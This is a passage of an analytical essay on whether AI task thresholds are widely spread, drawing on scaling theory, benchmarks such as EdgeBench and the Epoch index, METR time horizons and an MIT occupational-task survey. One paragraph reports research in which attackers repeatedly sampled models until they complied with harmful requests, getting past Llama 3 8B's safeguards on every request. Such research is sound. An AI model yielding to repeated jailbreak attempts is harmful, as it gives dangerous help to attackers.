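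If a network had learned everything several tasks require except one shared skill, it would master all of them when it learned that skill. Shared skills can thus cause tasks to be mastered together even when differences in frequency would have spread them out. But a skill that many tasks share comes up often, so it tends to be learned early. In the theory of Minniti and colleagues, the order in which skills are learned depends on each skill's frequency divided by how hard it is to learn given what the network already knows. To delay many tasks for long, a shared skill would have to be unusually hard as well as widely useful.

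Hierarchy also gives a reason to expect a power law. Broad routines, such as recognizing a noun phrase, are few and used constantly, while specialized ones, such as fixing an off-by-one error in a loop, are many and rarely used. Suppose each further level of specialization has twice as many skills as the one before, and each skill is needed a quarter as often. A skill's frequency then falls roughly as the square of its rank, which is the case α = 1. Minniti and colleagues found power laws in networks trained on similar hierarchies. Their predictions of the exponent were off by 1% to 6% for network size but were less accurate for data, where one error reached 27%. They have not tested the theory on natural language.

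### Trying the same problem again

The mathematics also applies when a model's ability stays fixed but it gets more attempts. If it solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance that $k$ attempts all fail is $(1-p)^k$, which falls exponentially. The average over many problems can fall much more slowly. If the problems' success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after $k$ attempts is $1/(k+1)$, or 9% after 10 attempts and 1% after 100. If every problem instead had a success probability of 0.1, the failure rate would be 35% after 10 attempts but only 0.003% after 100. The decline slows in the mixed set because the easy problems tend to be solved early, leaving mostly hard ones.

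Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues proved in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law $k^{-b}$ in the number of attempts $k$ if and only if the density of problems with success probability $p$ is proportional to $p^{b-1}$ as $p$ approaches zero. (They track the negative logarithm of the average success rate, which nearly equals the failure rate once failures are rare.) They checked this on existing data from Pythia, a family of open language models that repeatedly attempted 128 competition mathematics problems, and from attackers who repeatedly tried to get models such as Claude and GPT-4 to comply with 159 harmful requests. Failure on each problem or request fell exponentially with more attempts, and the averages mostly followed power laws.

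The exception was a small model, Llama 3 8B. Attackers got past its safeguards on every request within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no tail of nearly impossible requests, and the average failure rate fell faster than any power law. This is a rare real example of what happens without the spread, but it concerns attempts, not ability, so we can't use it to infer how the thresholds of tasks are distributed. It does suggest measuring the distribution directly. In tests on artificial data with a known exponent, Schaeffer and colleagues estimated the exponent with about a tenth of the usual error by fitting the distribution of difficulties instead of the average curve.

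### Looking inside the loss of real language models

Michaud and colleagues also measured the loss of Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters on each of about 10 million tokens. On some tokens the loss dropped at one model size, but on most it fell at several. They suggest that predicting most tokens draws on several skills at once. They concede that it might be simpler to suppose that even individual skills are learned gradually, and that some of the sharp drops could be noise, since they had only one training run at each size.

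Their attempt to count skills directly is weak evidence. They grouped 10,000 of the smallest model's predictions by which parameters each depended on, and compared the sizes of the groups. On a logarithmic plot of size against rank, the slope was −1.24. The theory predicted −1.08, but they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. On the parity puzzles, where they knew the true slope was −1.4, the same method gave −1.1.

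In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) split the change in loss during training among groups of similar examples and found frequent breakthroughs that the overall curve concealed. The largest test is by Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, who used more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens of text. They fitted an S-curve to the loss on each token they tracked and took its midpoint as the time at which the model learned that token. Many tokens had early midpoints, and the number with later midpoints fell roughly as a power law. The loss on a given token tended to drop at a similar time in separate runs, which makes noise a less likely explanation for the drops.

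An S-curve can be wide or narrow, so a good fit doesn't by itself show that learning is abrupt. Wang and colleagues then replaced every token's curve with one average curve, shifted to that token's learning time, and this still closely reproduced how fast the total loss fell. The result held whether they measured loss against training time, amount of data or model size. The shape of the total therefore depends mainly on when models learn different tokens, and much less on differences in how they learn each one.

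They also changed how the problems were spread across difficulty levels. With equal numbers of arithmetic problems at each of ten levels, the loss fell in nearly a straight line instead of a power law. The total loss still fell gradually because the levels became learnable at different times, but the shape of the curve depended on the mix of problems.

There is also some evidence that models learn several skills at the same time. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes a small model whose output changed in several ways at once between about steps 230 and 250 of training, as fragments of words gave way to whole ones. This happened in all five runs. But the measures all describe the same generated text, and spelling whole words is among the most basic skills that language tasks share, so this is one early transition rather than many separate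 tasks being learned together.

### From predicting text to doing tasks

*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracks 91 simple exercises that are closer to tasks than individual tokens are, such as turning a verb into its "-ing" form and then capitalizing it. It records when open models of 410 million to 13 billion parameters first pass a fixed level of accuracy on each exercise. The order was much the same from model to model, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, and combined exercises mostly came after their components. Copying came first, and multistep arithmetic was among the last. The thresholds for these exercises therefore seem to be spread out, in a fairly stable order. However, the method doesn't test how abruptly a model crosses each threshold, and the exercises are far simpler than most paid work.

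A model's loss can also improve while it gets worse at a task. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) tracks a Pythia model with 160 million parameters on a test of choosing which of two names correctly completes a sentence. Between training steps 1,000 and 5,000, the model's loss on ordinary text fell steadily from 3.73 to 2.80, while its accuracy on the test dropped below chance and then recovered.

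A deeper problem is that the loss weights each skill by how often it comes up in text, which may have little to do with how valuable the skill is. Wang and colleagues found that models learn the tokens in books and general web pages early and those in code and explicit reasoning late. Suppose there are 1,000 skills and α = 1. The last tenfold increase in data takes a network from 316 skills to all 1,000. These 684 new skills are more than two-thirds of the total, yet learning them removes only about 0.1% of the original loss, so progress would seem to have almost stopped if it were measured by loss alone.

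## Do total test scores move smoothly while single tasks jump?

Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, are more direct evidence on this question than prediction loss, because they count correct answers or finished work. Their totals rise more smoothly than scores on single tasks. But a benchmark's builders choose its tasks, so a smooth total may reflect their choices more than how thresholds are spread across real-world tasks.

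*Beyond the Imitation Game* (Srivastava, Rastogi and colleagues, 2022) introduced BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks. On some of the tasks, models barely improved until they reached a certain size and then improved abruptly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gathered many such cases. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of the jumps came from the scoring rule. For example, if only a perfect answer counts, steady progress on each digit of a sum looks like a jump.

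*How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (Owen, 2024) found that total scores are easier to forecast than scores on single tasks. When Owen extrapolated to models trained with ten times as much computation, his forecasts of the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult tasks, were off by 6 percentage points on average. For single BIG-bench tasks, the error was 18 points. *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (2023) also ranks BIG-bench tasks from most to least predictable. The gap between 6 and 18 doesn't prove that single tasks jump, because averaging also cancels measurement noise. If the errors on the 23 tasks were unrelated, averaging would cut an 18-point error to about 4 points. The actual error was 6, so most of the error seems to cancel, but not all of it.

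### Day-long tasks, hour by hour

In July 2026 the Chinese technology company ByteDance published *EdgeBench*, which compares single tasks with their average in much more detail. It has 134 tasks in science, software engineering, optimization, professional work, formal mathematics and games. Each task took human experts an average of 57 hours. Five AI models worked on every task in three separate 12-hour runs, and additional, longer runs brought the total to about 38,000 hours. A hidden grader scored the work at regular intervals, and the researchers plotted each model's best score so far.

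On single tasks, some curves climb steadily, while others stay flat for hours and then jump. In one task, the agent has to reconstruct the published analysis of the first gravitational-wave detection from the detectors' data. GPT-5.5 submitted 224 attempts in 12 hours and went from 42.8 to 67.0 out of 100. Only 27 of those attempts raised its best score by at least a tenth of a point. The largest jump came in the fifth hour, when the agent concentrated on calibrating the masses of the source and raised its score on one component from 64 to 89. That component makes up 30% of the grade, so the task score rose by about 7 points. In an average over 134 tasks, the same jump adds less than 0.06 points.

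The averages are very smooth. For each of the five models, a *log-sigmoid*, which is an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of time, fits the average with an R² of at least 0.997. R² is the share of the variation that a curve accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit. The fitting error fell steadily as the number of tasks in the average rose from one to all 134. The pattern also held in each of the six fields, and in 72-hour runs on just 18 tasks.

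An R² this high is less impressive than it sounds. A best score so far can never fall, and an average of many such scores is bound to be fairly smooth. The researchers also fitted the curve to the first 6.5 hours and predicted the rest to within one point. But the models' averages rose by only 2 to 4.5 points between the sixth hour and the twelfth, which left little room for a large error. Several other curves fit almost as well:

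| Curve fitted to the average | What could produce it | Typical error, in points out of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log-sigmoid | Finished parts of a task help with the rest | 0.390 |
| Log-probit | Difficulties follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale | 0.398 |
| Log-Gompertz | Growth winds down as it matures | 0.402 |
| Weibull | Repeated attempts, with nothing learned between them | 0.404 |
| Straight line in log time | The same gain from each doubling of time | 0.717 |

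The second row shows the toxicologists' model, in which insects have different tolerances. It fits worse than the first by less than a hundredth of a point, so this gives almost no reason to prefer one explanation to the other.

### Why would the average follow one curve?

The researchers prefer the log-sigmoid because of a theory about how work gets done. They treat a task as many small parts, each worth some points, and suppose that each finished part makes some unfinished ones easier. A program that runs at all, for example, makes its remaining bugs easier to find. Progress is then slow at first, because there is little to build on, and slow at the end, because there is little left to do. If $x$ is the finished share of the task and $u$ is the logarithm of working time, then

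$$\frac{dx}{du} = \beta\,x\,(1-x)$$

where β measures how fast finished parts unlock others. This simple product requires the influence to be well mixed, so that what matters is how much the agent has finished and not which parts.

Time enters as a logarithm because of a further assumption, that each step up in difficulty multiplies the amount of searching by a constant factor. Equal steps then take equal multiples of time. The solution is

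$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1 + (t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}$$

where $S_{\max}$ is the highest score within reach and $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time taken to get halfway there. If β is 1 and an agent gets halfway in one hour, it will be three-quarters of the way after three hours and 90% after nine.

A real task may have only a few large parts, so its score moves in steps, which averaging removes. An identity in the proof shows why the average follows a single log-sigmoid only if the tasks' midpoints and speeds are closely aligned:

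$$\text{average of } x_b(1-x_b) \;=\; \bar{x}(1-\bar{x}) \;-\; \text{variance of } x_b$$

Here $x_b$ is the finished share of task $b$ and $\bar{x}$ is the average over all tasks. If every task is half finished, the average is 0.5 and rises at its fastest rate, β/4. If instead half the tasks are complete and the other half haven't started, the average is still 0.5 but isn't rising. The more the tasks differ in their finished shares, the more slowly the average rises when it is near 0.5.

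This is nearly the opposite of the threshold-spread argument, because here the tasks share one underlying curve and averaging only removes random bumps around it.

In an experiment meant to support the theory, Claude Opus 4.8 spent 12 hours on each of 17 tasks, once in a continuous run and once in six fresh two-hour attempts. The continuous run averaged 43.0, while the best of the six attempts averaged 36.1. Earlier work therefore helps with later work, which counts against the Weibull curve in the table. But it could help just as much if the tasks' midpoints were far apart, so the experiment doesn't rule out a spread of difficulties.

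*EdgeBench* lists several conditions under which the law should fail. If midpoints are widely dispersed, the average may still be smooth and S-shaped, but the fitted midpoint and slope will depend on the time range examined. A few heavily weighted parts, such as one decisive step in a proof, can leave visible jumps in the average. Bottlenecks and chains of prerequisites break the assumption of good mixing and can produce a late takeoff, a long plateau or several successive S-curves. The law can also fail if longer work raises the ceiling, or if progress depends on a fixed cycle such as a daily delivery of data.

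These results measure progress against working time within a run, with the model held fixed. They show that abrupt progress on real, varied work can add up to a smooth average, but not how capable a model must be to master any given task. A task that takes GPT-5.5 ten hours might take its successor ten minutes, or nine hours. On 18 tasks where successive models' first attempts scored about the same, the average gain in two hours doubled roughly every three months between September 2025 and April 2026. Comparing models this way comes closer to measuring progress against ability, but an average over 18 tasks can't show whether single tasks jumped from one model to the next.

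### Joining tests on one scale

Most benchmarks can compare models for only a few years at best, because weak models all score near zero and strong ones near 100%. To compare models over a longer period, the research group Epoch AI combines more than three dozen benchmarks into its *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which requires at least four scores for each model. The index uses the formula from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which predicts a score from the gap between a model's capability and a test's difficulty.

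Two models that have no test in common can still be compared if a third model has taken both of their tests. Suppose the third model scores 90% on an easy test and 10% on a hard one, and both tests have a slope of 1. On the usual S-curve, that model is 2.2 units above the easy test and 2.2 below the hard one, so the tests are 4.4 units apart. A weaker model that gets 50% on the easy test and a stronger one that gets 50% on the hard test must also be 4.4 units apart. In practice, a computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until they best match the known scores. The size of a unit is set by convention, by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, 150.

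In a September 2026 update, Epoch AI fitted two straight lines to the record scores. The first rises by 6 points a year, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The second rises by 14 points a year and covers "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering and first appeared in September 2024. Thirteen of these models set a record on release, and all of them scored within about 2.2 points of the line, which is eight weeks of progress. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*. The trend line predicted about 168, with a 90% range of roughly 164 to 174, so the new record is at the top edge of that range. This single result could reflect a further speed-up or just an unusually good model.

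Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for the earlier speed-up by fitting eight kinds of curve to early data on four measures of progress and checking how well each curve predicted later results. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the index, a collection of mathematics tests, and the length of task that models can complete, as measured by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. Across those three, two separate lines fit best, with a one-off jump between them and the second line two to three times as steep as the first. On the index, the lines are 4.7 points apart in mid-September 2024, which equals about nine months of progress at the old rate.

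The size and date of the break depend on the method. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dated the break in the index to April 2024, before the first reasoning models, and found a 90% acceleration. For METR's measure, it dated the break to October 2024 and found an acceleration of only 40%. The fourth measure in the later study, a coding test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows models five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the later study might have missed a real change.

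A sudden gain equal to nine months of progress doesn't necessarily contradict the threshold-spread argument, because it could reflect a leap in ability itself instead of clustered task thresholds. Epoch's index can't fully separate the two, because Epoch infers ability from the scores. If thresholds cluster within one benchmark, the index can account for this by giving that benchmark a steep slope, so that a sudden rise from 20% to 80% counts as a small gain in ability. But if nearly every benchmark had its thresholds at the same level, the scores would look the same as after a leap in ability.

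Some outside evidence suggests that ability leapt in 2024. Around that time, developers began using more computation while models answered questions, and did more *reinforcement learning*, which is training that rewards successful results. But Epoch AI warns that the acceleration shows up in mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers automatically, and may not extend to other work. If it doesn't, ability didn't rise in general, and many tasks in those two fields may instead have depended on the same improvement.

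### Who chose the difficulties?

The main objection to all this evidence is that test-makers decide how the thresholds are spread. Adding tasks at one level of difficulty gives that level more weight in the aggregate score. With the same AI systems, a test-maker could make the score jump by writing a hundred variations on one problem, or make it rise gradually by spacing a hundred problems evenly from easy to hard.

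ByteDance's selection favours gradual curves. Its researchers looked for tasks with a ceiling that no current agent could reach, and where progress comes from continued work rather than a single attempt. This leaves out many tasks that an agent either gets right at once or doesn't. The objection applies less to BIG-bench, since hundreds of contributors wrote its tasks without agreeing on a spread of difficulty, but they were still trying to write tasks that would be hard for the models of the time.

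The fullest argument about this concerns METR's task suite, which rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person. METR estimates the task length at which a given model succeeds half the time, and that length has grown exponentially. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique from late 2025, suggests that this trend follows almost automatically from the way METR calculates it. The critique recovers the trend from each model's overall accuracy and the list of task lengths, without using data on which tasks the model solved. It also points out that the best models' progress during 2025 fell in the range from one to four hours, where the suite had only 14 tasks.

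A METR employee, speaking personally, replied that the formula doesn't cause the exponential trend, since even a crude straight-line fit produces one. The employee said the trend arises because the tasks' lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and models' raw scores rise at a roughly steady rate. One of the suite's builders added that they had designed it to span a wide range.

METR chose how to spread its tasks across lengths, but it could only observe how fast models moved on to longer tasks. Suppose that a suite has 20 tasks for each doubling of length, and that a model can do every task up to some limit. If the limit doubles every six months, the score rises in a straight line, by 20 tasks every six months. Now suppose that 100 of the tasks are between one and two hours long, with only a few at other lengths. The same models' scores would stay nearly flat for a long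 time, jump, and then flatten again. METR's choice of tasks is why its score doesn't follow that pattern, but it doesn't explain how fast the limit moves.

The builders also could not guarantee that models would find long tasks harder. A commenter on the critique gives the example of a calculator. People take much longer to multiply long numbers than short ones, but a calculator handles both easily until it runs out of digits. If models worked that way, a wide range of human times would not have spread out the thresholds. On METR's tasks, success does fall with length, so a wide range of lengths produces at least some spread of thresholds.

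The same builder noted that many other benchmarks cover a narrower range, and that models had gone from 0% to near-perfect scores on one mathematics test after another. The arithmetic predicts this for tests whose tasks are close in difficulty. A smooth total on a wide test therefore shows that tasks with widely separated thresholds exist, but not how much of the world's work lies at each level, because the builders decided how many tasks to put there.

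A second objection is that capability has no natural scale. Another commenter on *How to game the METR plot* compares three models' accuracy on METR's tasks: 66% for o3, 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.5. Measured by the length of task each can do, Claude Opus 4.5 is about twice as capable as GPT-5 and three times as capable as o3. The same results can therefore suggest either slow or explosive progress over the year. The commenter thinks intellectual performance seldom has units that would settle which is right, just as having twice another player's chess rating doesn't mean being twice as good at chess.

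The Epoch Capabilities Index has the same weakness. A one-point gain at 160 equals a one-point gain at 130 only because the formula assumes that scores on every benchmark follow an S-curve of the same basic shape. If newer tests focus more on mathematics and programming, which reasoning models do best, the index may also exaggerate the speed-up of 2024.

This objection weakens some evidence more than the rest. Smoothly stretching a scale can make any part of a curve steeper or flatter, though it can't create a break, so a straight line on an index is weak evidence of gradual progress. Owen's comparison is less affected because it compares the average score on a fixed list of tasks with the computation used in training, and neither quantity depends on an invented unit of ability, but the result still depends on who chose the tasks. Avoiding that problem would require a sample of the tasks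 people do at work, chosen without regard to how hard they are for AI.

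## How widely are the thresholds of real work spread?

The closest thing to such a sample comes from MIT FutureTech, a research group that asked experienced workers to rate AI's performance on thousands of written tasks from their own occupations. At the measured pace, the success rate on tasks of a given length would take about five years to rise from 25% to 75%. This slow rise suggests that the thresholds are widely spread, though noisy ratings could explain part of it. The tasks also leave out most work that isn't self-contained writing.

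*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT, 2026) contrasts two pictures of progress. Both plot a model's success rate against the time a task takes a person, with time on a logarithmic scale. In a "crashing wave", the curve is steep, so the model nearly always succeeds at tasks below a certain length and nearly always fails at longer ones. A better model shifts the curve toward longer tasks, and workers whose tasks are in the range it crosses see AI go from useless to reliable within a short time. In a "rising tide", the curve is almost flat, and a better model raises the success rate by a similar amount at every task length.

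The tasks come from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do in each occupation. GPT-4 selected the 11,768 of 18,786 tasks on which AI might cut a worker's time by at least 10%. GPT-5 then turned them into concrete assignments of about 150 words. One five-minute assignment is to produce three handwritten restaurant checks with the right taxes and discounts, and a week-long one is to produce a nine-month training program for future supervisors. Forty-one models released between June 2023 and August 2025 attempted the assignments, with each answer limited to 700 words.

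People with at least six months' experience in the occupation confirmed that each assignment was realistic and estimated how long it would take. They also rated five answers from 1 to 9 without knowing that AI had written them. A rating of 7 means a manager would accept the answer without edits. In the July 2026 version, which covers 6,648 tasks and 60,845 ratings, 60% of answers reached 7, about half reached 8 (the quality of an average worker), and 27% got a 9.

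### Two very different slopes

To measure how success depends on length, Mertens and colleagues fitted the curve

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta\,\log_{10} T$$

where $p$ is the chance that an answer gets at least a 7 and $T$ is the time the task takes a person. The left side is the *log-odds* of success, which is 0 at 50% and about 1.1 at 75%. The July estimate of β is −0.27, so for tasks with a 60% success rate, making the task ten times as long lowers success by only 6.6 percentage points.

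In the April version, based on 17,205 ratings, Mertens and colleagues estimated the slope at −0.31 and found a statistically clear effect of length in only six of 22 job families. By July, they found a clear effect in 11, even though the average slope had become slightly flatter. The early impression that length makes no difference in most fields was therefore partly a result of small samples. The steepest slope, for personal care and service, flattened from −0.93 to −0.39.

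METR's work on software and research tasks gives a much steeper curve. METR fits

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

separately for each model, where $t$ is the time the task takes a person and $h$ is the model's *time horizon*, the length at which it succeeds half the time. (Here β is positive, and a larger value means a steeper fall.) In a March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions, METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The length at which it succeeds 80% of the time was only about 70 minutes. So a task ten times as long cuts its success from 80% to 50%.

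Mertens and colleagues refitted METR's data and got a slope of −1.08, or −0.99 without the shortest tasks. They compare this directly with their own base-10 slope. The comparison seems fair, even though METR's own fits use base-2 logarithms, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) show in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. If the refitted slope were −1.08 per doubling of task length, it would be −3.6 per tenfold increase, much steeper than the −1.4 that METR's horizons for Opus 4.6 imply.

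| Tasks and models | Change in log-odds when a task is ten times as long | Orders of magnitude of length over which success falls from 75% to 25% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MIT survey, July 2026 version | −0.27 | 8.1 |
| MIT survey, April 2026 version | −0.31 | 7.1 |
| METR's tasks, refitted by Mertens and colleagues | −1.08 | 2.0 |
| METR's tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 only | −1.4 | 1.6 |

The last column shouldn't be taken literally for the MIT survey. Its fitted curve passes 75% success at tasks of half a minute and 25% at tasks of more than a century, but nearly all the tasks in the survey take between six minutes and five days. Over that range, the predicted success rate of the best models of mid-2024 falls only from 67% to 44%.

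### Flat curves and sudden rises

The flat curve is compatible with the most sudden rise possible, so it does not prove that thresholds are widely spread. If tasks lasting anywhere from a minute to a month all shared one threshold, a system crossing it would go from failing at every length to succeeding at every length, and its curve would be perfectly flat both before and after.

If length alone determined each task's threshold, every system would succeed at tasks up to a certain length and fail at all longer ones. The total would still rise one task at a time as that limit increased, as long as task lengths varied widely. A steep curve of success rate against task length, like METR's, therefore implies a sudden change for someone whose tasks are all about the same length, but it doesn't imply a leap in total capability.

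The theory that Mertens and colleagues offer for their curve leads to the same conclusion. They suppose that a task of length $T$ requires a chain of steps, and that the number of steps grows as $T^{\gamma}$. How many steps a model completes before a fatal mistake varies by chance, with a scatter of σ on a logarithmic scale. The slope is then

$$\beta = -\frac{\gamma}{\sigma}$$

An AI's success rate can fall slowly as tasks get longer, either because longer tasks add few steps that depend on one another or because results vary widely among tasks of the same length. Only the second would be evidence that thresholds are widely spread, and even then some of the variation could be luck on a single attempt.

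The change over time is a better guide, because it shows how success responds to progress. The July version estimates that the log-odds of success rise by 0.41 a year for the best models of each period. On tasks of an hour and a half, success rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. At that estimated rate, going from 25% to 75%, a rise of 2.2 in log-odds, would take 5.3 years.

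The same change happens faster on METR's tasks. In a January 2026 note on the limits of its measure, METR says that time horizons grew about sixfold in nine months, compared with a long-run pace of doubling every six or seven months. Given the slope for Opus 4.6, success on tasks of a given length would rise from 25% to 75% in about a year and a half at the recent pace, or about three years at the long-run pace.

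The MIT figure, a rise of 0.41 a year, corresponds roughly to a standard deviation of 4.4 years in the thresholds. If ability grew by half an order of magnitude of effective compute a year, the spread would be about 2.2 orders of magnitude, and a typical release would add at most about a tenth of the tasks. If ability grew twice as fast, the spread would be twice as wide. Both spreads are upper limits for these tasks at the assumed rates of growth, because gradual mastery of single tasks and noise in the ratings also slow the measured rise.

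Differences between fields explain little of this spread. Average success ranges from 50% in legal work to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair, where the survey covers only the written part of the job. With the log-odds of success rising 0.41 a year, that gap equals about two years of progress. Most of the spread must therefore come from differences among tasks within each field, or from luck and rating noise. The standard of success also matters, since "acceptable without edits" and "better than an average worker" are about three years of progress apart.

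Mertens and colleagues also calculate that the length of task models can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, which sounds faster than METR's trend. However, success rates in their data fall only slightly as tasks get longer, so a small improvement in success rate greatly increases the length of task models can do at any given rate. They therefore prefer to measure progress by the success rate itself. They project that models will reach success rates of 88% to 97% on most such tasks by 2030 if the trend and the shape of the curve relating success to task length both hold. The newest models in the survey date from August 2025, so the projection doesn't reflect developments in 2026.

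### Could bad measurement make the curve flat?

Errors in estimated lengths flatten a success curve, because some tasks that people estimate to be long are really short. Mertens and colleagues tested this by adding random errors to the lengths. The typical error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to make a true slope of −1.08 look like −0.27. METR checked its staff's estimates against timed attempts and found that 80% were within a factor of four, which implies a typical error of about a factor of two. Workers judging a short description may do worse, but probably not by enough to explain the whole difference between the slopes.

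The time a task takes humans, even if measured perfectly, may be a poor guide to how hard the task is for AI. METR calls human time a "very imperfect proxy" and notes that on SWE-Lancer, a test of paid programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the difficulty of each of METR's 228 tasks from the results of 26 models. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

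Nguyen and Fithian take the MIT result as a sign that task length predicts AI success poorly across a broad range of work. They point out that tasks can still differ greatly in difficulty when length fails to predict it. Such differences would support the threshold-spread argument just as well as differences that follow length.

The MIT survey also has a problem with long tasks, because the models had to keep their answers short. A week's work designing a training program was reduced to an answer of a page or two. Mertens and colleagues worry that the word limit hurt performance on longer tasks, which would make the true curve even flatter. The limit could also have raised scores on those tasks, if raters judged a plausible outline when the real job would require the finished program. The researchers note that 84% of answers were under 600 words, but this is weak evidence that the limit didn't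 matter, since the models had been told to be brief.

The ratings are another source of noise. Almost every answer got only one rating, so we can't directly measure how often two workers would disagree. Mertens and colleagues think such noise is unlikely to bias their estimates much, but random mistakes in a yes-or-no outcome flatten the curve. If a quarter of the ratings had nothing to do with quality, the slope would shrink by roughly a quarter. To turn METR's slope into MIT's, three-quarters of the ratings would have to be meaningless. That seems far too many, given that the researchers had already discarded 43% of the data they first collected.

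Raters who passed all four attention checks gave nearly the same slope for length as those who failed one. But with all models included, their ratings showed the log-odds of success rising by 0.41 a year, compared with only 0.34 among those who failed one. Careless ratings thus seem to hide some of the progress, and the true rise is probably somewhat faster than the survey suggests.

Combining strong and weak models in one fit can also flatten the curve, since each model's success rate drops sharply at a different point. This doesn't seem to explain the MIT result. Curves fitted to individual models were, with few exceptions, no steeper than the combined one. Newer and older models had almost identical slopes, −0.28 and −0.27. Large models had a steeper slope than small ones, −0.32 against −0.23, but it was still much shallower than METR's.

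METR's curve also has weaknesses. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in its enlarged collection take eight hours or longer (METR, 2026). In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the horizon of Opus 4.6. The trend is less sensitive to measurement error than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler finds that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

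The slope is also sensitive to a few failures on easy tasks. Models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, and the formula can fit these failures only by making the whole curve shallower. METR refitted the curve for Opus 4.6 as if it had solved every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this hypothetical model is strictly better, while its 80% horizon rose to over two hours. These figures imply a slope of about −2.1 instead of −1.4. The real difference in slope between METR's tasks and the MIT survey may therefore be larger than the table suggests.

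Mertens and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the two sets of tasks involve different kinds of work. Most of METR's tasks, such as finding a subtle bug, have one right outcome, while many of theirs can be done acceptably in many ways. That seems plausible, but lenient graders would produce much the same ratings as tasks with many good answers.

### Running the same task again

As with the zebrafish, repeated attempts can separate lasting differences from luck. If $p_i$ is a model's chance of success on task $i$ and $\bar{p}$ is its average over all tasks, then

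$$\text{variance of } p_i = P(\text{two attempts at the same task both succeed}) - \bar{p}^{\,2}$$

Suppose a model tries each task twice and succeeds on 60% of attempts overall. It would succeed on both attempts for 36% of tasks if all tasks were equally hard for it, and for 60% if it always succeeded at some tasks and always failed at the rest. If the observed figure were 55%, differences between tasks would account for about four-fifths of the variation in outcomes, and luck for the rest.

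METR typically has each model attempt each task eight times. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if success depended only on task length, and attempts were independent, about 60% of these sets would be all passes or all failures. The real figure was 83%. For most of METR's tasks, a given model either succeeds reliably or fails reliably, and tasks of the same length differ a good deal in difficulty. Sharp, widely spread thresholds would produce this pattern, although a task with a broken scoring program would also produce eight failures in a row.

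METR's average curve is therefore flatter than the curve for a typical task. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* calls these the "marginal" and "typical" success curves. A forecaster who used the average curve to predict how gradually AI will master one particular task would expect more warning than they would get.

Repeated attempts by one model show how many tasks are partly mastered at that moment, but not how much ability must grow to get a task from failure to success. For that, researchers need to repeat the same tasks with successive models. METR's March note happens to include a small example. It lists the six public tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 did not always solve, with the results for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later:

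| Task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training a small chatbot by reinforcement learning | 0% | 100% |
| Finding a formula that fits data | 0% | 83% |
| Writing a system to solve programming-contest problems | 25% | 100% |
| Predicting results from small training runs | 25% | 86% |
| Repairing a damaged language model | 50% | 100% |
| A local research question | 0% | 0% |

Two of the six tasks went from never being solved to nearly always being solved within one release. Six tasks are too few to prove much, and four of them belong to the same set of machine-learning problems, so one improvement might have helped with several. METR considers this plausible, since Opus 4.6 does particularly well on tasks that involve optimizing something. Excluding the public tasks lowers Opus 4.6's time horizon from 12 hours to about 7.

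The MIT survey can't separate sharpness from spread, because each model answered an assignment only once. An employer would care about the difference. If a model always does the same 70% of tasks well, the employer can hand those tasks to it, but if it fails at random 30% of the time, someone has to check all its work.

### Work that doesn't fit on a page

The MIT tasks probably understate the spread of thresholds across all work. Every assignment had to contain all the information needed and ask only for text. This leaves out physical work and tasks that involve opening files, using software or going back and forth with other people.

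METR's January note shows that time horizons can differ greatly between kinds of work. Horizons for mathematics are similar to those for software, but horizons for visual computer use, where a model has to operate a computer through its screen, are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models see poorly. If horizons for software and visual computer use both grew at the long-run pace for software, visual computer use would be about three or four years behind software. The note also puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

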